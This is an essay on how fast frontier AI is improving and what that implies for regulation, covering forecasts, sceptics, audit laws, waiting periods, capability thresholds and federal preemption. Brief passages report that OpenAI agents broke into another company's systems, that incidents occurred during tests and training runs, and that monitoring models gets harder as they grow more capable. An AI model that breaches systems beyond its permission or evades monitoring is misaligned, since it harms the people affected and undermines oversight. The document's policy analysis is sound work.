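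Some supporters think the acceleration they want to control would be enormous. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that Dean Ball, who signed, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the idea of pacing, projected from the trend in release dates that a new frontier model would arrive roughly every day by January 2027. By early December, the leading labs together were releasing a handful a month. Hammond doubted that daily releases would make sense and suspected that most new models would stay private, which would make his forecast very hard to check.

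People outside the labs also worry about acceleration. Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other university researchers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from labs and universities, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. As with the letter, though, someone can fear an explosion without thinking that one is under way.

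People in AI safety became more alarmed in November. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, as saying that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen in 2027 "after all". Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that killed very large numbers of people, or of a government being overthrown. Most people who worry about such risks expect them to be a few years away. They are a small, closely connected group, and much of the new alarm goes back to METR's report on Anthropic, so their warnings are not fully independent evidence.

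### Inside knowledge and commercial interest

Lab leaders gain from sounding impressed by their own models. Basu (2026) reported in *AI's great divergence* that Anthropic went public in November, and shares in a company whose models are improving twice as fast should be worth more. Lab leaders have oversold models before. Before GPT-5 came out, Altman compared it to an expert with a doctorate in every subject and said he felt useless beside it, according to Lovely in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, the Slovenian translation of an MIT Technology Review article. The model disappointed many users.

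Calling for a slowdown isn't necessarily bad for an AI company's business, even if dark warnings seem unlikely to attract investors. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, but only 27% of that went to serving paying customers, according to *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) in the Hungarian newspaper Világgazdaság. The other $6.5 billion went to training, research, free users and other uses. The article argues that shareholders might welcome a slower race because the company could spend less on its next model and earn more from its existing ones.

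The employees' letter isn't fully independent of the companies either. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. But some signatories go well beyond their employers' position. Drake Thomas of Anthropic put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%, which is not a figure a company would choose for marketing, though he called it very approximate.

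Field and colleagues found that university researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier labs. Lab staff may know something the others don't, or people who expect explosive growth may be more likely to join a frontier lab and stay there. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, about a year before the change of pace that Amodei describes, so lab staff were already less sceptical before that evidence existed. This slightly favours the second explanation, although lab staff in 2025 had also seen unreleased models.

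Sceptics have interests as well. Yann LeCun, who says that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, left Meta to start a company that is building an alternative to them. David Sacks, who dismissed the warnings in 2025 while he was Trump's chief AI adviser, is a venture capitalist. Discounting everyone with a stake in the answer would leave few people who know much about the subject.

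Insiders' claims are more trustworthy when outsiders can check them. Public measurements confirm that models keep improving, but most of the evidence for how much progress has recently accelerated comes from METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic. Until other labs allow a similar study, the main evidence for Amodei's claim about the whole industry is his word and that of his competitors.

### Two slowdowns that people announced too early

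**November 2024**

The Information reported in November 2024 that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic, and Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Marcus, who had predicted this for years, took these reports as confirmation that language models had reached diminishing returns, but Altman answered that "there is no wall".

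The reports about pretraining were largely right. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and it was only a modest improvement. Perplexity also barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, according to figures that OpenAI published two years later. But pretraining is only one stage, and AI as a whole was speeding up. In December 2024, a month after the reports, OpenAI announced o3, which did far better at mathematics and reasoning because of reinforcement learning. The best score on Epoch's index had been rising faster since April of that year, in the clearest acceleration on record.

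Perplexity fell steeply again in 2026, so pretraining had not permanently stopped improving models either. The researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey in December 2024, just after the reports, gave an earlier date for human-level machines than respondents had the year before.

**August 2025**

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 after more advance publicity than any earlier model. Lovely writes that technical faults overshadowed the launch, and that OpenAI cut off access to all its older models without warning, then quickly reversed the decision. GPT-5 had the best benchmark scores of any model, but many people felt, perhaps unfairly, that it was a step backwards in everyday use.

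US officials drew a much larger conclusion. Sacks declared that the predictions of doom had been wrong, arguing that the leading models were at similar levels, whereas the doomers had expected one to improve itself and leave the rest behind. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction and now effectively disproved. Lovely reports that people who feared excessive regulation more than AI, especially those who had moved from the industry to Washington, saw a chance to change the approach to safety.

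Sacks had a point about self-improvement. By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both still said that AI did not yet build its successors on its own, and their best public models scored equally on Epoch's index. But the poor reception of GPT-5 couldn't show that AGI was far off. The model was only slightly below the trend on that index, and its users were comparing it with models a few months old. People who compared it with GPT-4, released two years earlier, saw a large improvement. Nine months after GPT-5's launch, METR's estimate of the longest time horizon had risen from about 3 hours to at least 16.

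One spectacular proof doesn't show that AGI is close, just as a disappointing launch didn't prove that it was far away. In *The five most important debates in AI right now*, which he wrote with Derek Thompson, Timothy B. Lee recalls that in November 2025 everybody was asking whether AI was a bubble. A year later, he and Thompson listed recursive self-improvement in 2027 as a separate debate and set out both sides. AI technology changed a lot during that year, but probably less than the conversation about it did.

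### What the sceptics deny

Very few informed people now deny that models are still improving, and agreement on this version of the claim is about as close to unanimous as it gets in this field. Lovely mentions a group of researchers, often called AI ethicists, who think the pace of progress is exaggerated and AGI is close to science fiction, but their view still allows for some progress. Marcus and LeCun also accept that newer models do many things better than older ones.

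There is much less agreement about whether progress has accelerated. Naam argues that the public trend has been steady since 2024, and that his figures on real tasks at OpenAI show slow growth. Toby Ord expects noticeable slowing from 2027 onwards. Part of his argument is that reinforcement learning used to take up a tiny share of training compute, so a lab could multiply it many times over at little cost. Once it costs as much as pretraining, each further tenfold increase multiplies an already very large cost by ten. Ord's forecast could be right even if progress did speed up in 2026.

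Other sceptics doubt that AI can yet do the research that would drive an explosion. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) describes programs that propose and test changes to themselves, including some that make them better at finding further changes, but cautions that this is not a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers gave agents the research questions behind unpublished papers. Before the experiment, seven of twelve co-authors gave an agent at most a 30% chance of producing a paper that the original researchers would accept, even weakly. Seven expected a lack of creativity and judgement to be the main reason for failure. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both of the resulting papers.

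In the Cybernews survey, 26% of respondents said that AI capable of improving itself with little human help already existed, and another 21% expected it within two years. Opinion is split, and the people most confident that progress has sped up are concentrated in two labs and the organisations that work closely with them. They may be right, since they have seen the most, but the evidence does not show that informed people agree that progress has sped up.

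The widest disagreement is about whether this progress leads to AGI. LeCun thinks that language models are the wrong kind of system for it, however much they improve. Marcus has argued for years that making models larger won't make them reliable, and this September he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. Among Cybernews' respondents, 52% thought that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, while 19% thought current methods were enough.

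But some people who think AGI needs a breakthrough also think it is near or already here. About 66% of the same respondents said AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. The two groups add up to 118%, so at least 18% of respondents belong to both. They presumably think someone has already made the breakthrough or soon will.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI methods may improve quickly, but argue that businesses and institutions will take decades to adopt them, as they did with electricity. Scott Alexander, who takes fast progress much more seriously, partly agrees. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he puts the chance of an AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027 and 50% by 2034, but gives only even odds that such an AI would be doing half of those jobs within ten years of its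 arrival. He also lists reasons why AGI might come later, including poor long-term memory, a worldwide shortage of compute around 2028, and a lack of training data at the top of the human range.

Researchers can have a view on what the labs should do without settling any of this. Nearly 40% of Cybernews' respondents wanted the most powerful AI to develop more slowly, and another 16% wanted a temporary suspension. A quarter preferred the current pace. More of them wanted to slow down than believed AI could already improve itself or soon would.

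## How the belief about pace bears on regulation

Members of Congress need some view of how fast models are improving when they vote on an AI bill, but they don't need to decide when AGI will arrive. A law can take years to write and put into effect, and the models it covers change in the meantime. Amodei worries in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments' first steps are already at least a year behind the technology.

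### How pace enters a policy argument

Legislators who expect models to be much the same in two years lose little by waiting for a better bill. Those who expect far more capable models must weigh an imperfect law now against a better one that may come too late. They could also slow AI development until a better law is ready. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes Irreplaceable, a group that began campaigning in early December for a halt to all frontier AI development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a pause would give Congress time to write a good law.

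Pace also determines how soon a law goes out of date. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would make the largest labs hire licensed auditors every six months. The audit rules would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). If time horizons double every four months, they grow 2.8-fold between audits and 512-fold before the rules expire. If they double every seven months, they grow 1.8-fold and 35-fold. On the faster trend, even though three years is short for an American law, Congress would be renewing rules written for a very different technology.

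The pace of progress also affects how long legislators can wait for evidence before acting. Suppose models show a clear warning sign k doublings of their time horizon before they could cause a disaster. If the horizon doubles every T months, the warning comes kT months ahead, and a law passed in response helps only if it takes effect within that time. With three doublings of warning (a number invented for this example), legislators would have 21 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, but only 12 if it doubles every four. If a law takes 18 months to pass and take effect, waiting for the warning works only at the slower pace.

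Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected serious risks but couldn't say what form they would take, so detailed rules might have created paperwork and missed the real dangers. The company therefore supported laws that made labs disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. He now wants binding rules, chiefly because Claude Mythos Preview showed that models can threaten the security of banks and infrastructure. He changed his mind because of evidence of danger, and he is in a hurry because progress is fast. He also mentions the Collingridge dilemma, that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Faster progress makes the dilemma worse by leaving less time between when the effects become clear and when they become hard to manage.

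A belief about pace sometimes leads people to rule out slowing AI down. If nothing can slow AI, a waiting period is pointless and governments should concentrate on defences, such as more secure software. This conclusion assumes that progress cannot be stopped, which measuring its speed cannot prove.

### An audit law with an 18-month delay

In July 2026, Illinois' governor signed SB 315, a safety law for frontier developers that requires audits from 2028, about 18 months later. Before the first audit, time horizons would grow about 23-fold if they doubled every four months, the recent estimate, or about sixfold if they doubled every seven months, which is close to the average since 2019.

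| Doubling time | Growth in 18 months | A 16-hour horizon becomes | Chance of completing a 100-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 23-fold | 362 hours | 68% |
| 7 months | 6-fold | 95 hours | 49% |
| Progress has stalled | None | 16 hours | 25% |

The starting point is METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview. The last column assumes that the odds of success fall by a third each time a task doubles in length, as they did for Claude Opus 4.5.

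The horizon grows 23-fold on the faster trend, but the chance of completing a given 100-hour task less than triples. Risk also depends on whether the task is harmful, whether any person or model attempts it, whether the model's safeguards block the attempt, and whether defenders notice in time. Defenders can use the same models to find their own weaknesses, so a longer horizon could even make some attacks less likely to succeed.

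Risk can be high even when the horizon isn't growing. An attacker who could make ten independent attempts at the 100-hour task, each with a 25% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 94% of the time, so most of the danger from that attacker already exists in the "stalled" row. The difference between 25% and 68% matters much more for an attack that allows only one attempt.

How much Illinois' delay matters therefore depends on the pace, but it doesn't matter 23 times as much on one trend as on the other. If progress stalled, the state would go 18 months without audits of models much like today's, while labs prepared and auditors learned the job. On the fast trend, auditors would start work when models could do tasks that take a skilled person nine weeks. Their methods would stay useful longer if they checked that a lab follows an up-to-date safety plan than if they ran a fixed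 list of tests.

The largest labs could probably have been ready sooner. Anthropic promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, and Amodei writes that the company had begun working with them by the end of November. Smaller developers might need longer. Auditors might too, because few people have done this work.

### Two opposite conclusions from the same fact

Senator Bernie Sanders called it "insane to continue building a rapidly expanding technology" that leading experts say nobody can control. He wants the country to treat AI as a national emergency, AP reports. His argument depends on the lack of control as well as the pace. Rapid progress alone doesn't make regulation urgent. Phone cameras, for example, improved quickly for years without needing an emergency law. The case for urgent regulation also requires that the danger is growing faster than people's ability to contain it,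 and that a law passed soon would help.

Decent evidence supports the first half of that premise. Agents from OpenAI broke into another company's systems in July. Nat Purser, who works at a research institute that supports mandatory audits, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. Whether a law would help depends on what it requires.

Other people conclude that regulation is futile because progress has not stopped, but this follows only if progress continued because nobody could stop it. No government has yet imposed a binding limit on frontier training, and the labs' own pauses lasted weeks, so little has been done to stop it. Even if nobody could stop progress, most regulation could still be useful, just as building codes are useful although nobody can stop hurricanes.

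In a 2023 post, Altman and colleagues doubted that a halt would work but proposed an international authority that could inspect the most capable projects, audit them and restrict what they deploy. Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare*, a Romanian news report from the time, presented the post as an appeal for regulation.

The version about China is more specific. Trump has argued that slowing AI development would give China an advantage, according to TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, yapay zekayı olabildiğince "hızlı" geliştirme çağrısı yaptı*. For that to happen, a rule would have to slow US labs by more than their lead while Chinese labs kept up their speed. Reporting an incident takes some staff time but causes almost no delay. Even if each of Amodei's proposed waits stopped all research, using up a seven-month lead would take three 90-day waits or four 60-day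 waits. The argument has force against a long halt by the United States alone, but little against the other rules people are proposing.

### The rules on offer

Amodei's essay of 30 November has five principles for a federal law covering only frontier companies. He wants risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and regulation of the pace of capability gains. OpenAI published its own proposal hours later. The main rules and proposals differ in force as much as in content:

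| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | What brings a company under it | Could it block training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's principles | Proposal for a federal law | Developing frontier models | Yes |
| OpenAI's limits | Proposal for an industry standard | Reaching a capability threshold | Yes, if labs complied |
| White House accord | Signed in September, voluntary | Signing it | No |
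| California, New York and Illinois laws | Binding, with some duties still to start | Mainly being a large frontier developer | No |
| EU AI Act | Binding | Selling a general-purpose model in Europe | No, but it can block sales |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | Developer's size and model's capability | No |

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) identifies enforcement as the main difference between the two labs' proposals. Amodei asks Congress for government agencies, licensed auditors and the power to block dangerous models. OpenAI has not said what role the government would play, so a lab that broke the standard would risk only its reputation.

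The accord has a similar weakness, since its signatories can abandon it at any time. It calls for internal and external auditors, AP reports, and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. Altman, Amodei, Musk, Pichai, Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed it with Trump 17 days after Amodei's first essay, faster than any legislature could have acted. The accord is therefore most useful as a stopgap while Congress considers a statute.

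### Rules worth having at any pace

Governments can justify requiring reports of serious incidents without taking a view on the pace of AI progress. Existing models have broken into real companies' systems, and people would go on using those models for years even if every lab stopped developing better ones tomorrow.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The largest developers must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours for an incident report. House Democrats have asked five frontier companies to report incidents to Congress within 48 hours, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*

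Pace does affect how short those deadlines should be. Suppose a model misbehaves on the day its training ends. Under California's ordinary deadline, the state might not hear of it for 15 days. By then, Anthropic's 14-day wait would be over and the model could be helping to build its successor. A 72-hour deadline avoids this and adds very little to a company's burden.

Outside evaluation is in the same class. Amodei wants government agencies or licensed organisations to test models for national security risks, including dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. He also wants evaluators inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. Diario TI reports that he models this arrangement on banking supervision.

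thezvi supports these ideas but doubts that they have teeth. He can't see how to specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game, or Anthropic for that matter. Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps its own policy alongside it. He adds that evaluators haven't received everything that "employee-like access" suggests, because labs also want to protect their intellectual property. These are good reasons to let a regulator decide what evaluators may see. They are weaker reasons for doing without evaluators, since METR learned far more inside Anthropic than anyone had from outside, even though the public can read only part of it.

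Evaluations can keep pace with development if they are tied to events rather than dates. Amodei would require a risk assessment each time a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally. A lab that produced twelve such models a year would therefore do many more assessments than a lab that produced two. An annual audit might miss several generations of models. Assessments tied to training and internal use would also cover models that are never sold, which many existing rules largely miss.

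### Rules that capability triggers

Rules that apply only once a model reaches a stated level should appeal to people who disagree about the pace of progress. If the sceptics are right and dangerous models are decades away, such rules will seldom apply and will cost little. If progress is fast, the law will already be in place, and nobody will have to wait 18 months for a legislature to react.

Choosing the trigger is difficult. Most existing laws use training compute because regulators can estimate it before a model is finished. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Epoch AI's estimates put GPT-4 above that threshold and DeepSeek-V3, a more capable model, well below it. California's threshold for a frontier model is 10²⁶ operations, and Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is about two-thirds of that.

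European and Californian legislators anticipated that their definitions would need updating. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new act of parliament, and can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. California's technology department must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year. The faster algorithms improve, the more these laws depend on officials acting promptly.

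The Commission also has the strongest powers now in force. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to test a model itself, order its developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. But these powers mostly concern models on sale in Europe, so they would have little effect on a lab in California that kept a model for its own research.

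Capability would be a better trigger than compute if regulators could measure it. In his fifth principle, Amodei considers limits on compute but prefers to block the training or use of models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. He wants a qualified agency to set the thresholds and suggests CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, as a candidate. Diario TI notes that he does not say what the thresholds should be. To block training at a threshold, an agency would also need a forecast of the model's capability, because nobody knows exactly how capable a model will be until training is well under way.

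OpenAI wants labs to define the thresholds using perplexity and other evaluations. Before passing the first threshold, a lab would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what its model does, since OpenAI has found that more capable models are harder to monitor. The limits could rise as safety methods improve or as people become more capable.

That criterion is sensible because it concerns a safeguard that matters for almost every other risk. Perplexity is a poor measure for the rest of the plan, though. OpenAI wants to limit how smart AI becomes relative to people, but language models have predicted text better than people for years. A perplexity score can show that one model is ahead of another, but not how far either is ahead of people at science or persuasion. Labs would need a separate test for that, and they would have to agree on it before any of them got close enough to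 the limit to have a commercial reason to dispute the result.

### Rules that need fast progress

Amodei's waiting period is the clearest example of a rule that depends on pace. For the first 60 to 90 days, a lab could use a much more capable new model for safety work but not to advance the next frontier models. An agency could extend the wait. UA.News reports that Amodei likens the waiting period to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, which slow a chain reaction.

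The comparison is apt because the wait slows research more when AI does more of it. METR roughly estimates that Anthropic is progressing at 2 times its earlier pace and would progress at 1.2 times that earlier pace without AI. If a lab in that position gave up all AI help for 90 days, it would lose 40% of its normal progress, or about 36 days' worth. The actual loss would be smaller, since the lab could keep using its older models. If AI came to do nine-tenths of the work, the loss by the same calculation would be 81 days.

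The effect is much larger if generations also come faster. Suppose AI does all the research and a lab needs one month to produce each new generation. A 90-day wait would stretch that to about four months, cutting the lab's pace by about three quarters. If each generation took a year, the same wait would cut the pace by only about a fifth. The rule would therefore slow labs much more during an intelligence explosion than when progress is slow, as a speed limit should. It would be a waste of effort only if AI never contributes much to its own development.

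A cap on yearly capability gains, which Altman and colleagues suggested in 2023, would work in much the same way. A limit of ten points a year on Epoch's index would constrain labs now, when the frontier is gaining about 14 to 16. If progress slowed to eight points a year, the limit would have no effect.

Other politicians want to go further than a speed limit. ANI's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, responded to Amodei's September plan by calling for a ban on self-improving AI. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that safety experts think Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. The case for banning superintelligence does not depend entirely on fast progress. If such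 AI is far off, a ban prohibits nothing that anyone can do yet, and it is easier to pass before companies have invested in work it would prohibit. But Congress would have to define superintelligence, and a vague definition would matter more the faster models approach that point.

### Regulatory capture

Many critics think that the leading labs want regulation because it would protect them. Economists call it "regulatory capture" when an industry gets a regulator to serve its interests. In 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, claims that the organisations likely to do the outside audits share funders and personal ties with Anthropic, so the company would in effect supervise its rivals.

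Anthropic would have less control than the author claims, since Amodei's plan also allows government agencies to do the testing. But AI safety is a small field, and many evaluators know the people they would evaluate. Congress could reduce this problem by having the regulator assign auditors to companies and pay them from a levy on the industry. In banking supervision, which Amodei uses as his model for AI regulation, the examiners work for the regulator. Assigning auditors wouldn't guarantee their independence, but it would prevent a lab from choosing a friendly auditor or dropping a strict one.

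In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked, giving the company's critics better evidence. The draft would have overridden state laws, which is hard to reconcile with the essay Amodei published a month later. According to UA.News, one of Anthropic's lobbyists promised to revise the draft. Charlie Bullock, of the research organisation LawAI, thinks Anthropic lobbies for minimal oversight whatever its chief executive writes in his essays, Diario TI reports.

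The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public and most of them distrust the industry. His point is fair about the present debate but applies less well to the years after a law passes, when an agency writes the details and company lawyers may be the only people still paying attention.

Whether a rule would protect the leading labs depends partly on which companies it burdens. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would restrict the leaders and spare everyone behind them, so it would be an odd way for a leader to keep its position. An expensive licence for every developer would suit the leaders much better. The draft by Obernolte and Trahan applied its strictest duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This exempts start-ups from those duties, though a fast-growing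 challenger would still bear the full cost of compliance once its revenue passed that threshold.

### What delay would cost

Huang argues for speed because he expects it to bring prosperity. "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else", he told CBS in September, so his argument doesn't depend on China. He added that companies should never ship unsafe products (Yeni Şafak, *Nvidia CEO urges AI development 'as fast as we can'*). At a meeting on AI hosted by King Charles, he said that lawmakers should regulate products (Stanciuc, 2026, *Regulate the products*).

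Nvidia sells the chips that labs use to train models, so Huang has an interest in more training. His view is still reasonable for most software, where the harm comes from what customers do with it. It works badly for a model that a lab uses only to build the next one, because that model never becomes a product. The incidents of 2026 also happened inside the labs, during tests and training runs.

Lost benefits are still a serious objection to slowing down. If better AI would eventually prevent a million deaths a year, a rule that postponed this by 90 days would lead to about 250,000 more deaths. The delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a disaster that killed a billion people by more than one in 4,000. These numbers are invented, and people who reject Amodei's account of the risks would doubt that a delay lowers the chance at all. But the example shows that neither side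 can settle the argument by counting only the lost benefits or only the reduced risk.

The delay might also do less harm than this, since models are only one of the things that hold up a new treatment. Amodei says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through regulation. Ninety days is about 3% of that, though repeated waits would add up. He thinks drug regulators could save far more time by preparing to accept good AI simulations in place of some experiments.

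### Where Washington and the states stand

The Trump administration opposes binding safety rules. Trump wrote in the autumn that he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI (MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*). His officials have been less consistent. In May, after previews of Mythos, they considered requiring labs to get clearance before releasing certain models, and the economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the idea to drug approval, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. They seem to have been responding to one model's cybersecurity abilities, much as Amodei was.

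Democrats take control of Congress in January without an agreed plan. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to begin with a pause on advanced AI development. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, has proposed enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Trahan has drafted a bill, the CLAIM Act, that would make developers liable when their models do something that would be unlawful for a person. National Law Review predicts that hearings and demands for documents will come first, because committees can begin those without the president's signature.

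Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, gives the Democrats 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. If they all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. They would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to override a veto. He thinks bills might win that many Republican votes on several subjects, including the theft of model weights, chip smuggling, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and "kill switches" for shutting models down.

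Almost everything on Wiblin's list would be worth having however fast AI progresses. A senator who thinks AGI is a fantasy can still vote to stop China from stealing American software. Rules based on the assumption of fast progress have fewer supporters in Congress, although much of the public shares that assumption. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans thought that AI had been developing too fast. Their answers reflect what they want, and few of them would have had the measurements of progress in mind.

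### Federal preemption

States have passed most of the binding AI rules in the United States, and the administration has spent a year trying to override them. An executive order in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override some state laws. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

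Colorado rewrote its AI law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC complained that the new version drops important testing requirements. But Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the executive order, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to similar federal moves.

Congress could settle the matter with a statute, but it has had trouble agreeing on one. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI rules, and the Senate rejected the idea 99 to 1. Amodei opposed the ban because AI was advancing "too head-spinningly fast" and in ten years "all bets are off" (Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states*). Supporters of preemption also appeal to speed. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute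 warns that a patchwork of state laws could disrupt innovation at a critical time.

The argument against a patchwork of state laws is stronger for rules on how businesses use AI, which can differ from state to state, than for frontier safety rules. A lab doesn't train a separate model for each state, and it can usually satisfy several states by following the strictest rule, unless their rules conflict. Preemption is also riskier when progress is fast, because a federal law that bars states from adding their own rules locks in rules based on what Congress knew when it voted.

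The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July after he and Trahan split up their June draft. It would require labs to publish information about their models, report incidents and submit to independent audits. Obernolte said Congress had to keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By September he was calling the process "frustratingly slow" (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

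As introduced, the bill would stop states from placing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, and would replace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. In November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a floor, so that more protective state laws would survive. Amodei now favours a floor too, and wants companies to remain liable for negligence even if they comply with every rule. AP reported on 4 December that lawmakers still hadn't agreed on preemption. According to National Law Review, Congress has become far less likely to override the states now that Democrats are taking over.

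A federal floor would require the courts or an agency to decide what counts as "more protective". That could be hard to judge if, for example, a state demanded incident reports within 72 hours but covered fewer kinds of incident than a federal law with a 15-day deadline. If models are changing every few months, the answer could also depend on when a judge considers the case.
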